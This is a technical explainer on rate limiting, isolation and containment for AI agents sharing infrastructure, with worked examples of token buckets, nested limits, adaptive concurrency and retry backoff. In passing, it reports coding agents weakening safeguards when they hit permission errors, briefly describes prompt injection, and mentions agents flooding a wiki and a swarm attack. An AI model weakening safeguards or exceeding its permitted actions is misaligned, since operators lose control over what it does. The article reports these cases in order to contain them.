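# Rate limiting and isolation between AI agents in shared infrastructure

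## What agents share and what can go wrong between them

Rate limiting and isolation control how programs use shared machines and services. A rate limit caps how many requests, units of text or actions a system accepts in a given period. Isolation stops one program from reading, changing or slowing what belongs to another. Operators of websites and computing centres have long used both to keep one customer from degrading service for the rest. Now that large numbers of AI agents run on the same infrastructure, both techniques also serve to limit the damage when an agent malfunctions, comes under an attacker's control or works towards something its operator never intended.

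An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The model reads the text so far and writes a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command, reading a file or querying a service. Software around the model carries out the request, usually inside a confined environment called a sandbox, then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call, or when something outside stops it.

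The text grows with every round. *Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports median lengths between 98,000 and 124,000 tokens in public records of programming sessions. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. An agent may also start a sub-agent to do part of its task. The sub-agent has its own text and its own loop, but to the parent its whole run is a single long tool call.

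### The shared resources

Each round of the loop draws on the model servers once and then, through the tool call, on almost anything else that the operator has connected. The agents often belong to different tenants, meaning customers, teams or projects that use the same infrastructure. They meet at these points:

| Shared resource | What agents use it for | What one agent can do to others through it |
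|---|---|---|
| Model servers | Every model call | Lengthen the queue; push others' stored text out of memory |
| Host machines | Running sandboxes | Use up processor time, memory or disk capacity |
| Networks | Fetching code, data and web pages | Saturate a link; reach services that belong to someone else |
| Package repositories | Installing software | Slow downloads; leave behind a harmful package |
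| Caches | Reusing earlier results | Displace others' entries; read what others looked up |
| Credentials | Acting under a person's or team's account | Use rights that the owner granted for another task |
| Memory stores | Keeping notes and documents between tasks | Read others' records; plant false ones |
| Quotas of outside services | Calling a code host or search service | Spend the allowance of the whole account |

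The load on these resources is uneven. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests made on a large agent platform over two weeks. Five per cent of the sessions produced 56.1% of the requests. The median request had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and for the median request 98.1% of the input was already cached. If the servers remove one agent's cached text to make room for another's, they therefore have to process a large amount of text again.

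Agents share some resources by design. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard multi-agent design, in which a coordinating agent gives subtasks to specialised agents and all of them use the same short-term memory, tools and long-term storage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats to such systems, many of which arise from shared memory or from authority that one agent passes to another. Nguyen and colleagues compiled the list partly with generative AI and had an expert review it, so it is more useful as a catalogue of possible threats than as evidence that they occur in practice.

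### Contention

Contention occurs when one agent's use of a shared resource slows another, as can happen with shared file storage. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) logged activity on a Harvard computing cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026. Coding agents explore a project by listing directories and searching through files. Per user, they walked through directory trees 7.9 times as often as humans did and ran 6.7 times as many recursive searches. Each file an agent inspects requires several small requests to a metadata server, which tracks file names, sizes and permissions, so one agent working through a large tree can saturate the server and slow everyone who depends on it.

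A rate limit on metadata requests would keep the server below saturation, and isolation, such as keeping a local copy of the files on the agent's own machine, would take much of the load off the server. But neither the process nor the account is the right unit to limit, because every tool call starts a new process and one account may run several agents. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues add that a limit low enough to stop a storm of requests might also throttle a legitimate parallel job.

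The same thing happens on services that no tenant controls. On August 17, 2026, a new traffic peak overloaded equipment in one data centre of GitHub, the code-hosting company, and degraded the authentication path that many of its products share. GitHub (2026) reported that client retries then made the problem worse. Requests to one service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000, according to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. Engineers restored service by cutting retries and blocking some requests. The company is now also separating critical systems so that they no longer depend on the same components.

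GitHub did not blame agents for the outage, but it said in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *GitHub traces 7-hour outage to critical infrastructure failure* that monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. Its chief technology officer had written in the spring that agentic workflows had "accelerated sharply", according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. Agents probably account for a good part of the growth, but nobody has published their share of the peak.

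### The passing of information, instructions or compromise

An agent can also receive something from another agent that it should never have had: a secret, an instruction, or software controlled by an attacker. On the Harvard cluster, many people and their agents work on the same login nodes, the machines through which users enter the system. Agents there put secrets into commands, logs and job scripts that other users could see. In three weeks the researchers counted 127 exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a service. They reported the security problems they found and proposed that the system itself reject commands containing credentials.

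A rate limit does little to prevent this harm, because reading one key once is enough to cause it. The remedy is isolation, which need not add much delay. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a document search shared by several tenants, in which the server checks each tenant's access rights before any text reaches the model. In the paper's tests, this check eliminated leakage between tenants and added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

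Isolation can also be weaker than described. *Sema Code* (2026) warns that when several agents run in one process with common state, one user's conversation history may turn up in another's, so it gives each agent its own resources. *Aeon* (2026) addresses a similar leak in a cache by dividing the cache into 64 parts and using a fixed formula to assign each session to one of them. The design is meant for more than 100,000 sessions on one machine, or over 1,500 per part on average. Sessions in the same part stay separate only if the cache also checks which session each entry belongs to.

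A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read, so a sentence in a downloaded file can redirect an agent. This attack is called prompt injection. Among agent users at Harvard, 58.1% copied code or installed packages from outside, while 15.6% ran a web search. Package repositories are therefore a more likely source of injected instructions than search pages, and most tenants cannot do without them.

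### Harm to outsiders

Many small actions by agents can add up to harm for someone who has no agents. In September 2026, researchers reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had posted some 18,000 messages to DSEwiki, a German programmers' wiki that anyone can edit. OpenAI was still reviewing the findings when Khaleej Times published AFP's account, *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). The damage can be much worse than clutter. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer that involved roughly 1,200 agents.

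Isolation addresses the wiki case, since an agent with no network route to the site cannot post there. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 agents, the average agent left nine messages or fewer, which hardly any rate limit on individual agents would catch. A cap on the total number of messages from all the operator's agents to any one outside site would have caught the problem early.

### How agents differ from people and ordinary programs

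The tools for sharing a computing cluster fairly, such as job queues and usage accounts, were built when the users were people. Agents at Harvard issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, against 0.17 for humans. Users with agents made up 19.5% of all users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. People who adopt agents may have had heavier workloads to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in pace.

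Agents make tool calls at an uneven pace. Xia and colleagues found that they alternate between busy phases, in which one short tool call follows another, and long waits for a test suite, a person or a sub-agent. Busy phases lasted a median of 17 to 22 seconds, while waits of more than two seconds made up 99% of the time spent on tool calls. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that processor demand also comes in short bursts, when commands run locally. An hourly average is therefore a poor guide to the load in the busiest second. A cap near the average restricts normal bursts, but one high enough to allow them also lets a runaway agent run at the peak rate all day.

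Agents run day and night. The Harvard agents worked through nights and weekends, and the median age of an agent process was 7.5 days. On the platform that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied, automatic triggers started 35.8% of tasks, spread fairly evenly around the clock. Those tasks were lighter than the ones people started, so constant activity is not necessarily heavy. But when something goes wrong at night, there may be nobody there to step in.

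An ordinary program follows steps its author fixed in advance, so an operator can set limits to match. An agent chooses each action based on the last result, so the operator may not know beforehand which resources it will load. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that reading files, which loads the file system, made up 29.8–41.7% of tool calls in three configurations of one workload. Elsewhere in the study, fetching web pages, which loads the network, reached 42.3%.

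At Harvard, some agents weakened a safeguard when they hit a permission error or a missing package, instead of fixing the cause. But after a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for humans. Agents may respond sensibly when a refusal includes a reason, though it would be unwise to rely on this.

Sub-agents make the load harder to see. They may be busiest while their parent waits, apparently idle, so a limit that tracks only the parent misses them. It is less clear how much they multiply the load at any one moment. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues looked at pairs of model requests that branched from the same earlier request and found that only 0.225% of the pairs overlapped in time. That is reassuring for the model servers on that platform, but it doesn't show how often tool calls from several branches ran at the same time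 on one host.

### What containment means

Containment means keeping the harm from a misbehaving agent within known bounds until somebody stops it. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent can take in a given time. If the limit is 60 actions a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to notice the problem and stop the agent, the agent can take about 600 actions. Isolation restricts those actions to the files, services and accounts on the agent's side of the separation.

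A rate limit on incoming requests can miss most of the work they cause. AWS's *Multi-tenancy and resource optimization* advises customers to enforce limits at every layer tenants share, because one admitted request can set off long-running work further down. In that case, the operator also needs a concurrency limit, which caps how many requests or tool calls are in progress at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a maximum number of concurrent agents per tenant separately from rate limits, and separate storage for each tenant's data as a further measure.

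Rate limiting and isolation do not prevent mistakes in the actions they allow. When a certain delete command on the Harvard cluster used a variable to name the directory, the variable was empty in 3.5% of runs, so the command targeted the wrong location. A single command like this is far below any plausible rate limit. Isolation can protect the neighbours' files, but the agent is deliberately given access to its own project and can destroy it in one permitted step.

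### An illustrative fleet

Suppose five tenants run 40 coding agents each, 200 in all. The agents' sandboxes run on four hosts, each with 128 GB of memory and 50 agents. All the agents send their model calls to one endpoint, the network address in front of a group of model servers, and install software from one package repository.

Splitting a host's memory equally among its 50 agents gives each one 2.56 GB, before subtracting what the host's own software uses. At the median pace of the Harvard agents, the fleet of 200 issues about 700 commands a minute, compared with 34 for 200 people. If every agent starts one sub-agent, 400 loops are running instead of the 200 the operator deployed. A test suite that exhausts one host's memory can disrupt the 49 other agents on that host. A flood of requests to the model endpoint, or a harmful package in the repository, can affect all 200 agents.

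## How a rate limiter decides what to let through

A rate limiter admits, delays or refuses each request to a shared resource. It needs a rule for how many requests may pass in a given time, a unit to count in, and a way to decide whose limit each request counts against. Most limiters use a token bucket, a leaky bucket, a fixed window or a sliding window. A web service that refuses a request normally returns error code 429 ("too many requests") and may include the number of seconds to wait.

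### The token bucket

Each agent has an imaginary bucket that holds at most b permits and gains r permits a second. One permit admits one request. (Programmers usually call the permits tokens, hence the name, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.) When a request arrives, the limiter does the following:

1. It adds the permits that have accumulated since it last checked, without ever filling the bucket beyond b.
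2. If the bucket holds at least one permit, the limiter removes one and admits the request.
3. If the bucket holds less than one, the limiter leaves it unchanged and either refuses the request or holds it until the next permit arrives.

At the start of any t-second interval, the bucket holds at most b permits, and it gains at most rt more during the interval. Each admitted request uses one permit, so the limiter admits at most b + rt requests in that time. This bound holds however the agent behaves, which makes it useful for containment.

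Suppose b is 50 and r is 1. An agent that has been waiting for a test suite has a full bucket, so it can make 50 calls at once and then one per second. Over a busy phase of 20 seconds, close to the median that Xia and colleagues measured, it can make 70 calls without a refusal. An agent stuck in a loop starts with the same 50 permits and then gets one per second, so it can make at most 50 + 3,600 = 3,650 calls in an hour.

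The median agent on the Harvard cluster would issue about 212 commands in that hour, so this limit still allows a runaway agent 17 times the normal amount. The operator could lower r to 0.1, which cuts the hourly maximum to 410 and keeps the burst of 50. But an empty bucket would then take 500 seconds to fill instead of 50, and a healthy agent with two busy phases in quick succession would have to wait.

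### The leaky bucket and the generic cell rate algorithm

Two different algorithms are called leaky bucket. In one, the bucket is a counter. Each admitted request adds a unit, the count drains at a constant rate, and the limiter refuses any request that would make the bucket overflow. This is equivalent to a token bucket, except that it counts used capacity instead of available tokens. With the same settings, both admit exactly the same requests.

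In the other algorithm, the bucket is a queue that releases requests at a fixed rate, so no burst gets through. If the queue releases one call a second, an agent's burst of 50 calls takes 49 seconds to leave, even if the service could have handled all of them at once. This protects a fragile service well, but it can cause long delays for agents that have done nothing wrong.

The generic cell rate algorithm, which comes from telecommunications networks, makes the same decisions as a token bucket using a single stored time. Let T = 1/r be the spacing between requests at the permitted rate r. The limiter stores the theoretical arrival time (TAT), which is when the next evenly spaced request would be due. It admits a request unless it arrives more than a tolerance τ before the TAT. After admitting a request, the limiter sets the new TAT to T plus the later of the old TAT and the request's arrival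 time. A refused request leaves the TAT unchanged.

Setting τ = (b − 1)T gives the same result as a bucket of b permits. In the example, T is one second and τ is 49 seconds. Fifty simultaneous calls push the TAT 50 seconds into the future, and the next call passes one second later, when the TAT is 49 seconds away. A host with thousands of sub-agents therefore needs to store only one timestamp for each, which the limiter can also use to calculate how long a refused caller has to wait.

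### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed-window limiter counts the requests in each minute and starts again from zero in the next. *Beta feature*, from the data-analysis company Splunk, describes a limiter of this kind for agents that use Splunk's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. An administrator can cap the total number of tool calls and set a separate cap for each tool.

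A limiter that counts calls in fixed windows can let through up to twice its limit in a short burst across the boundary between two windows. Under a limit of 60 calls a minute, an agent can make 60 calls in the last two seconds of one minute and another 60 in the first two seconds of the next. The service then receives 120 calls in four seconds, although each minute's count is within the limit.

A sliding window always covers the last 60 seconds, so it has no such boundary. The exact version stores the time of every admitted request and admits a new one only if fewer than 60 fall within the window. Another version uses less memory. It keeps one counter for the current minute and one for the previous minute, and estimates how many requests fall within the window. Fifteen seconds into a minute, three quarters of the previous minute is still inside the window, so the limiter counts three quarters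 of that minute's requests. If there were 60, it counts 45 and leaves room for 15 more. But if all 60 came in the last two seconds of that minute, 75 requests can get through in about 17 seconds.

For a limit of 60 a minute, the algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | What it stores for each caller | Most calls admitted within four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, b = 60 | Permits left and time of last update | 64 |
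| Generic cell rate algorithm, same settings | One timestamp | 64 |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | The waiting requests | 5 |
| Fixed window | One counter | 120 |
| Exact sliding window | Up to 60 timestamps | 60 |

A token bucket with 60 permits can also exceed 60 requests a minute, because it can admit 60 at once and 60 more over the following minute. To prevent this, the operator has to make the bucket smaller. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns customers that the company may enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, in which case a short burst triggers errors even if the minute's total is within the limit.

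Operators can also combine windows of different lengths. According to its *Rate limits*, the software service Vaam allows each user 60 read requests in any minute but only 1,000 in any hour. A looping agent that reads at full speed uses up the hour's allowance in about 17 minutes. The short window allows bursts and the long one limits the average rate, roughly as b and r do in a bucket.

### What to count

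Requests are the easiest unit to count, but they may have little to do with what the agent is doing. Scalekit, which sells login software for agents, points out that a single tool call over MCP is a short sequence of requests, so a limit of five requests a second allows closer to one tool call a second. A user of the Cursor code editor reported in *Atlassian MCP plugin aggressively spams HTTP requests on connect* that the plugin sent hundreds of requests in about 40 seconds just after connecting, before the agent had done any work. In *Atlassian MCP Server Rate Limits*, Dawson (2026) describes being locked out of Atlassian's server for at least half an hour after asking it for a list of 30 cards. Neither user could tell from the task how many requests it would generate.

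Counting text tokens measures the load on a model server more closely than counting requests. OpenAI gives the example of a customer with limits of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute who sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each. The customer reaches the request limit after using little more than 1% of the token limit. Agents tend to reach the token limit first. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues found a median of 70,026 input tokens per request, and only two requests of that size fit within 150,000 tokens. Only about 1,300 of those 70,026 tokens were new, so the count depends heavily on how the limiter treats cached input. Output is harder to count because its length isn't known when the request arrives. The limiter has to either reserve permits for the longest possible answer, which wastes capacity, or deduct them afterwards, which lets some callers exceed their limits.

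A concurrency limit catches slow work that a request limit can miss, because a tool call that runs for an hour holds its place the whole time but counts as only one request. Sentry's *Rate Limits* describes both kinds of limit on its error-tracking service. AWS allows 180 active sessions per account in a region on its own MCP server, and 90 per user, so two busy users can use up the account's limit. But a concurrency limit does little against an agent that makes many quick calls. A limit of ten concurrent calls lets through up to 360,000 calls an hour if each takes a tenth of a second.

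A spending limit covers all of these at once, if the prices reflect the real costs. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate spend limits for an organisation and for each of its projects. A customer who reaches one has to raise it or wait for the monthly reset, and retrying does not help. But a monthly budget is a fixed window, so a runaway agent can spend all of it on the first night and stop every other agent on that budget.

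None of these units separates harmless actions from irreversible ones. Vaam partly addresses this by allowing 60 reads a minute but only 10 writes. However, its writes include both creating and deleting, and ten deletions a minute could empty a small project before anybody noticed. For irreversible actions it makes more sense to set r to zero. The bound b + rt then becomes b, so a task with five deletion permits can delete only five things however long it runs, unless a person grants more. The operator must first work out which calls are irreversible, which is easy for a tool named "delete" and much harder for a general command line.

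### Whom to charge

Every choice of identity can make a limit too strict in some cases and too loose in others:

| Charged to | Too strict when | Too loose when |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Many agents share an office or cloud gateway | One agent uses several addresses |
| Key | A whole fleet uses the same key | One tenant creates many keys |
| User | One person runs several agents | An organisation has many users |
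| Task | A large task needs more calls than usual | An agent splits its work into new tasks |
| Tree of sub-agents | One sub-agent spends what the others need | An agent starts work outside the tree, for example as a scheduled job |

Published limits differ widely. dbt Labs' *API rate limits* allows 5,000 requests a minute from each network address, whether or not they come from agents. Senso's *What is the rate limit?* allows 60 a minute for each key, counted across the customer's whole fleet. If the 200 agents in the illustrative fleet shared one key, each would get 0.3 requests a minute, less than a tenth of the median pace at Harvard.

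Counting requests per user is fairer, until one user has several agents. Sentry's MCP server caps each user at 60 requests a minute. *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (nate, 2026) quotes issue 844 on the project's public list, which reports that three or four parallel automation runs on one user's account "saturate the limit within seconds". At the median Harvard pace, four agents would make only 14 calls a minute in total, so those runs were either unusually busy or, more likely, sent their requests in a burst. A limit with the same hourly total but a larger burst allowance might have let them through.

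The same post, published by a company that sells rate-limiting software, describes a GitHub user whose count rose from 2,995 to 4,192 requests within seconds while an editor extension was using GitHub's MCP server. The limit was 5,000 an hour. nate also hit that limit about two minutes into a conversation with an agent. Using the whole allowance in that time would take over 40 requests a second, so other software on the account had probably used some of it already. Buildkite, which runs software builds, counts agent requests separately to avoid this problem. According to its *Remote MCP server rate limits*, each user gets 50 agent requests a minute, which don't count towards the organisation's ordinary quota. A runaway agent can therefore block its owner's other agents, but not the organisation's build system.

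Some services can't tell who is calling. Many agent programs expect to register themselves automatically with any service they connect to. According to AI Engineer, an engineer named Morrow explained at an April 2026 conference that GitHub considered allowing this but rejected it, partly because it had no defensible way to group the self-registered programs into rate-limit buckets. If each registration gets its own bucket, a program can get more permits by registering again.

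### Nested limits for sub-agents

An agent that can start sub-agents can get around a per-agent limit without using a false identity. If each of 20 sub-agents has its own bucket of 50 permits, refilled at one per second, together they can make 73,000 calls in an hour, and starting more sub-agents raises that total.

The operator can stop this by nesting the buckets, so that every call needs a permit from the sub-agent's bucket, the task's bucket and the tenant's bucket. If the task's bucket holds 100 permits and gains two a second, the task can make at most 7,300 calls in an hour, whether it has two sub-agents or 200. A tenant with 40 agents might have a bucket that holds 400 permits and gains ten a second, which allows at most 36,400 calls in an hour. Separate buckets for the 40 agents would allow 146,000. At the Harvard pace, the 40 agents together need about 2.4 calls a second, so the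 tenant's limit would rarely interfere with normal work.

The limiter must take all three permits together or none of them. Otherwise an agent loses permits from its own bucket for calls that the limiter then rejects because the tenant's bucket is empty. One busy task can also empty the tenant's bucket and block the others. Linux addresses this problem for network traffic with the hierarchical token bucket, which gives each member a guaranteed rate and lets it borrow its parent's spare capacity up to a ceiling. If 20 tasks share a tenant's ten permits a second, each task could have a guarantee of 0.5 permits a second and a ceiling of two.

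In June 2026, some sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started too many parallel sub-agents and used up subscribers' allowances faster than expected, according to PC Watch's *Anthropic、バグ修正に伴いClaude Pro/Maxの利用上限をリセット* (2026). The fault was in how Anthropic handled requests to its Opus 4.8 model. The company fixed it and reset the five-hour and weekly limits for all Pro and Max subscribers. The account limits had capped total usage, but they did not stop one faulty session from using up the allowance its owner needed for other work. A tighter limit on each session's tree of sub-agents would have kept most of that allowance available.

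### How model providers build their limits

Anthropic uses the token bucket, with permits that return continuously. *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains that Anthropic measures requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and that a customer who exceeds any of these limits gets a 429 error showing which one and how long to wait. Customers belong to tiers called Start, Build and Scale, each with a monthly spend cap, while the largest can negotiate their own terms. Anthropic starts new customers on low limits to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises them automatically as an organisation builds a record of use. The published limits are maximums that Anthropic does not guarantee, so an operator can stay within them and still find capacity unavailable.

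The limits apply to the whole organisation. On the version of the service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells, the entry-level limits apply to each workspace instead, and AWS's *Rate limits* says that models in the same family share one allowance. Moving half a fleet of agents from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't increase the fleet's total allowance.

OpenAI sets limits for the organisation and for each project within it, but not for individual users. OpenAI's *Rate limits* also describes a separate limit on long requests to models such as GPT-5.5, which affects agents because their text grows with every round. For batch jobs, OpenAI caps the number of input tokens waiting in the queue and stops counting them when the job is done. This is a concurrency limit measured in tokens, and it suits jobs that customers don't expect to finish within a minute.

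These limits protect the provider and keep its customers from affecting each other, but they do much less to isolate the tenants of a single customer. If the five tenants of the illustrative fleet all use one Anthropic organisation, a looping agent in one tenant can use up the model allowance of the other four. Separate OpenAI projects would isolate the tenants, provided the operator sets the project limits low enough that one project can't exhaust the organisation's total. Inside a project, the 40 agents still compete for one allowance. The operator has to supply the limits for agents and tasks, because only the operator's software tracks which sub-agent belongs to which task.

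### Limiting identified agents instead of blocking them

Websites face the same problem with agents they know nothing about, and many refuse them all because they can't distinguish a personal assistant from a crawler that collects training data in bulk. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries over 16% of internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers unless a site permits them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites should admit agents at a limited rate and block only those that behave maliciously. It argues that people can read most websites without asking permission, so an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person and no more.

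Under the proposal, each request would carry a few extra lines naming the agent, the kind of user it represents, its purpose and the request rate it expects to need. These lines could also include proof that the user has a subscription. An anonymous personal agent would get free access at a limited rate, a subscriber's agent would get what the subscriber paid for, and a company that collects training data would negotiate a licence. Each publisher would set its own limits. The proposal is a design, so no one has yet measured how well such limits would work.

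An agent can lie about all of this. Bandara and colleagues therefore want operators to sign their requests cryptographically and publish the matching keys in a registry, much as mail servers sign email. They accept that signatures would make impersonation harder but not impossible. A signature also proves only which operator sent the request, so an operator could still label its training crawler as a personal assistant and send it with a valid signature.

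An attacker can also spread requests over many false identities, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists among the threats from users of AI services. One possible defence is to check who customers are. Ansari notes that such checks usually deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs, and are harder to apply to huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

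A genuine identity can also be shared, since one operator may run agents for millions of people. If a site gives the operator a single allowance, one person's runaway agent can use it up for everybody. If the site gives each user a separate allowance, it relies on the operator to report truthfully how many users there are, and the proposal lets agents describe their users as anonymous. It is probably best to nest the limits here too, with a cap on the signed operator and smaller ones for its users. Agents without a signature could share a small allowance, though one agent making too many requests could use it up for the others.

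Publishers also block crawlers because they get so few readers in return. According to Cloudflare, in mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. A rate limit would reduce the load on the publisher's servers, but it would not bring back any readers. The publisher therefore needs to either license its content to the companies that run training crawlers or block those crawlers. Rate limits make much more sense for agents that fetch a page because somebody asked for it, as long as the site can identify them.

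## Limits that change with load and behaviour

A fixed limit suits only one level of demand and capacity. Suppose the endpoint of the illustrative fleet can handle 100 model calls a second, and the operator allows each of the 200 agents 0.5 calls a second. At night, when only 20 agents are active, they may make only 10 calls a second between them, and capacity for another 90 goes unused even if they all have work waiting. If half the servers fail on a busy afternoon, capacity falls to 50 calls a second while the limits still allow 100. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* therefore advises against static limits. It recommends letting tenants exceed their normal limits when load is low and enforcing strict limits when it is high.

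The load from a single agent also changes as it works. In *CONCUR*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced a large batch of agents running on the DeepSeek-V3 model. As the agents' texts grew, they filled the model servers' cache. The servers then discarded the cached text of agents waiting for tools and had to process it again when those agents resumed. This repeated work took up 49.1% of the running time, and adding agents reduced total output. A fixed cap on the number of agents would have been either too high for most of the run or so low that it wasted memory early on.

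### Adjusting to load

A controller can find a suitable limit by trial and error. Additive increase with multiplicative decrease, the method computers use to share internet links, raises the limit by a fixed amount after each round without congestion and cuts it by a fixed fraction, usually half, after a round with congestion.

Suppose the controller limits how many model calls are in progress at once. It adjusts the limit every ten seconds, adding two after a good round and halving it after a bad one. The servers can handle 20 calls at once until a fault in round 6 reduces this to eight:

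| Round | Calls the servers can handle | Limit | Result | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | Normal | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | Normal | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | Normal | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | Congested | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 | Normal | 13 |
| 6 | 8 | 13 | Congested | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | Normal | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Normal | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | 10 | Congested | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | Normal | 7 |

The fault overloads the servers for one round, after which the limit stays near the reduced capacity. A fixed limit of 20 would have admitted two and a half times what the servers could handle until somebody noticed. Recovery is slower because the limit needs seven good rounds, or 70 seconds, to climb from 7 to 21 after the repair. The constant probing also leaves some capacity unused. When the servers can handle 20 calls, the limit swings between 10 and 22 and averages about 16.

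Halving also evens out shares. If two tenants have separate controllers with limits of 16 and 4, adding the same amount to both limits leaves the gap at 12, but halving both limits also halves the gap. After three congested rounds the gap is 1.5. This only works if both controllers detect the same congestion, and a tenant that runs ten controllers ends up with ten shares.

Chen and colleagues apply the method to whole agents instead of single calls. When the servers run low on memory, their controller pauses some agents between steps and resumes them later. They report up to 4.09 times the throughput on Qwen3-32B and up to 1.90 times on DeepSeek-V3. These results come from batch jobs, where nobody is waiting for a particular agent, whereas a paused agent in an interactive session would look stuck to the user.

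### Setting a concurrency limit from measured delay

The controller should detect congestion before the servers start to fail. Delay is the usual sign, and Little's law relates it to the number of requests in progress. When load is steady,

requests in progress = arrival rate × time in the system.

If two model calls arrive each second and each takes ten seconds, 20 are in progress on average. If the servers can finish at most two calls a second, a concurrency limit of 20 keeps them fully busy. With 30 calls in progress, they still finish two a second, so each call takes 30 ÷ 2 = 15 seconds, including five spent waiting. With ten in progress, they finish only one a second.

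The operator can therefore estimate the right concurrency limit by multiplying the highest completion rate by the delay on an uncongested system, here 2 calls a second × 10 seconds = 20 calls. A controller that keeps measuring both can adjust the limit as capacity changes. Even a fixed concurrency limit adapts to some extent. If a fault doubles the time per call to 20 seconds, a limit of 20 admits only one new call a second, whereas a token bucket set to two a second would keep admitting two.

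Delay is a less reliable sign of congestion for agents than for web pages. A model call takes longer if the answer is long, and a test suite may run for an hour on an idle machine. A controller that treats such delays as congestion lowers the limit unnecessarily. Comparing only calls of the same kind, or dividing the delay by the number of tokens generated, helps prevent this.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delay-based controller for coding agents that share one account with a model provider. Before building it, the team ran 11 agents at once in April 2026, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The controller raises its limit on simultaneous calls by 0.5 when the average delay is within a target, and halves the limit when the delay exceeds the target or a call fails. The default target is three seconds for Anthropic's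 service and ten for models run locally with Ollama.

In six scenarios on a simulated model service, each with 10 to 50 agents, 73–100% of the agents failed without HiveMind and 0–18% failed with it. The adaptive limit seems to have contributed little to this improvement. When parts of HiveMind were switched off in the 11-agent scenario, one agent failed without the adaptive limit and seven failed without automatic retries, compared with none under the complete system. A difference of one agent means little, since two of the 11 failed under the complete system in the main test. The simulated agents also failed at the first error that reached them, which makes retries look as valuable as possible.

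### When refused requests come back

Clients usually retry refused requests, which adds load. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 120 new ones each second, and clients retry every refused request one second later. The server receives 120 requests in the first second, 140 in the next and 300 in the tenth, when it refuses 200. If new demand then drops to 90 a second, the server can handle only ten retries a second and needs another 20 seconds to clear the backlog. In practice it would take longer, because refusing requests also uses server capacity.

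Refused calls can also distort research. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) examines when agents choose to step into online discussions. When the researchers ran more than four agents at once, about 82% of calls failed in some conditions, compared with under 2% when they ran one or two at a time. Their software at first recorded these errors as the agent not responding, which could easily have been mistaken for a finding about when agents choose to step in.

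Exponential backoff reduces the load from retries by doubling the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight, up to some maximum. If a server refuses many agents at once and they all wait the same length of time, they will all retry together. The client program therefore adds a random delay, known as jitter.

Too little jitter leaves retries bunched together. In Agyemang and colleagues' formula, the random part of the wait is never longer than the initial wait. With an initial wait of one second, an eight-second wait becomes eight to nine seconds, so 50 agents using the formula independently would all retry within the same second. If each agent picked a random wait between zero and eight seconds, only about six would retry per second. HiveMind avoids the problem by queueing all the retries and making them itself.

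Many programs leave out jitter. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examined 113 retry settings in open-source Python projects. Only one added a random delay, and 31% retried immediately. The settings came from 23 projects, so these proportions are rough.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If every attempt fails with probability p and a layer retries up to n times, it makes 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ attempts per request on average. With three retries per layer, this gives:

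| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts with one layer | Upper bound with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

About 5% of model calls return errors, according to a 2026 survey by the monitoring company Datadog, cited in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026). At that rate the extra traffic from retries is barely noticeable, so there is little reason to remove a layer of retries before a serious failure.

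Agent software can easily add layers of retries. The program that runs the agents in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries a rate-limited call up to eight times, with backoff and jitter, for a total of up to nine attempts. If a client library beneath such a program and a gateway beneath the library each made up to three attempts, one call could become as many as 81 requests. If they all failed, the model might read the error message and make the call again.

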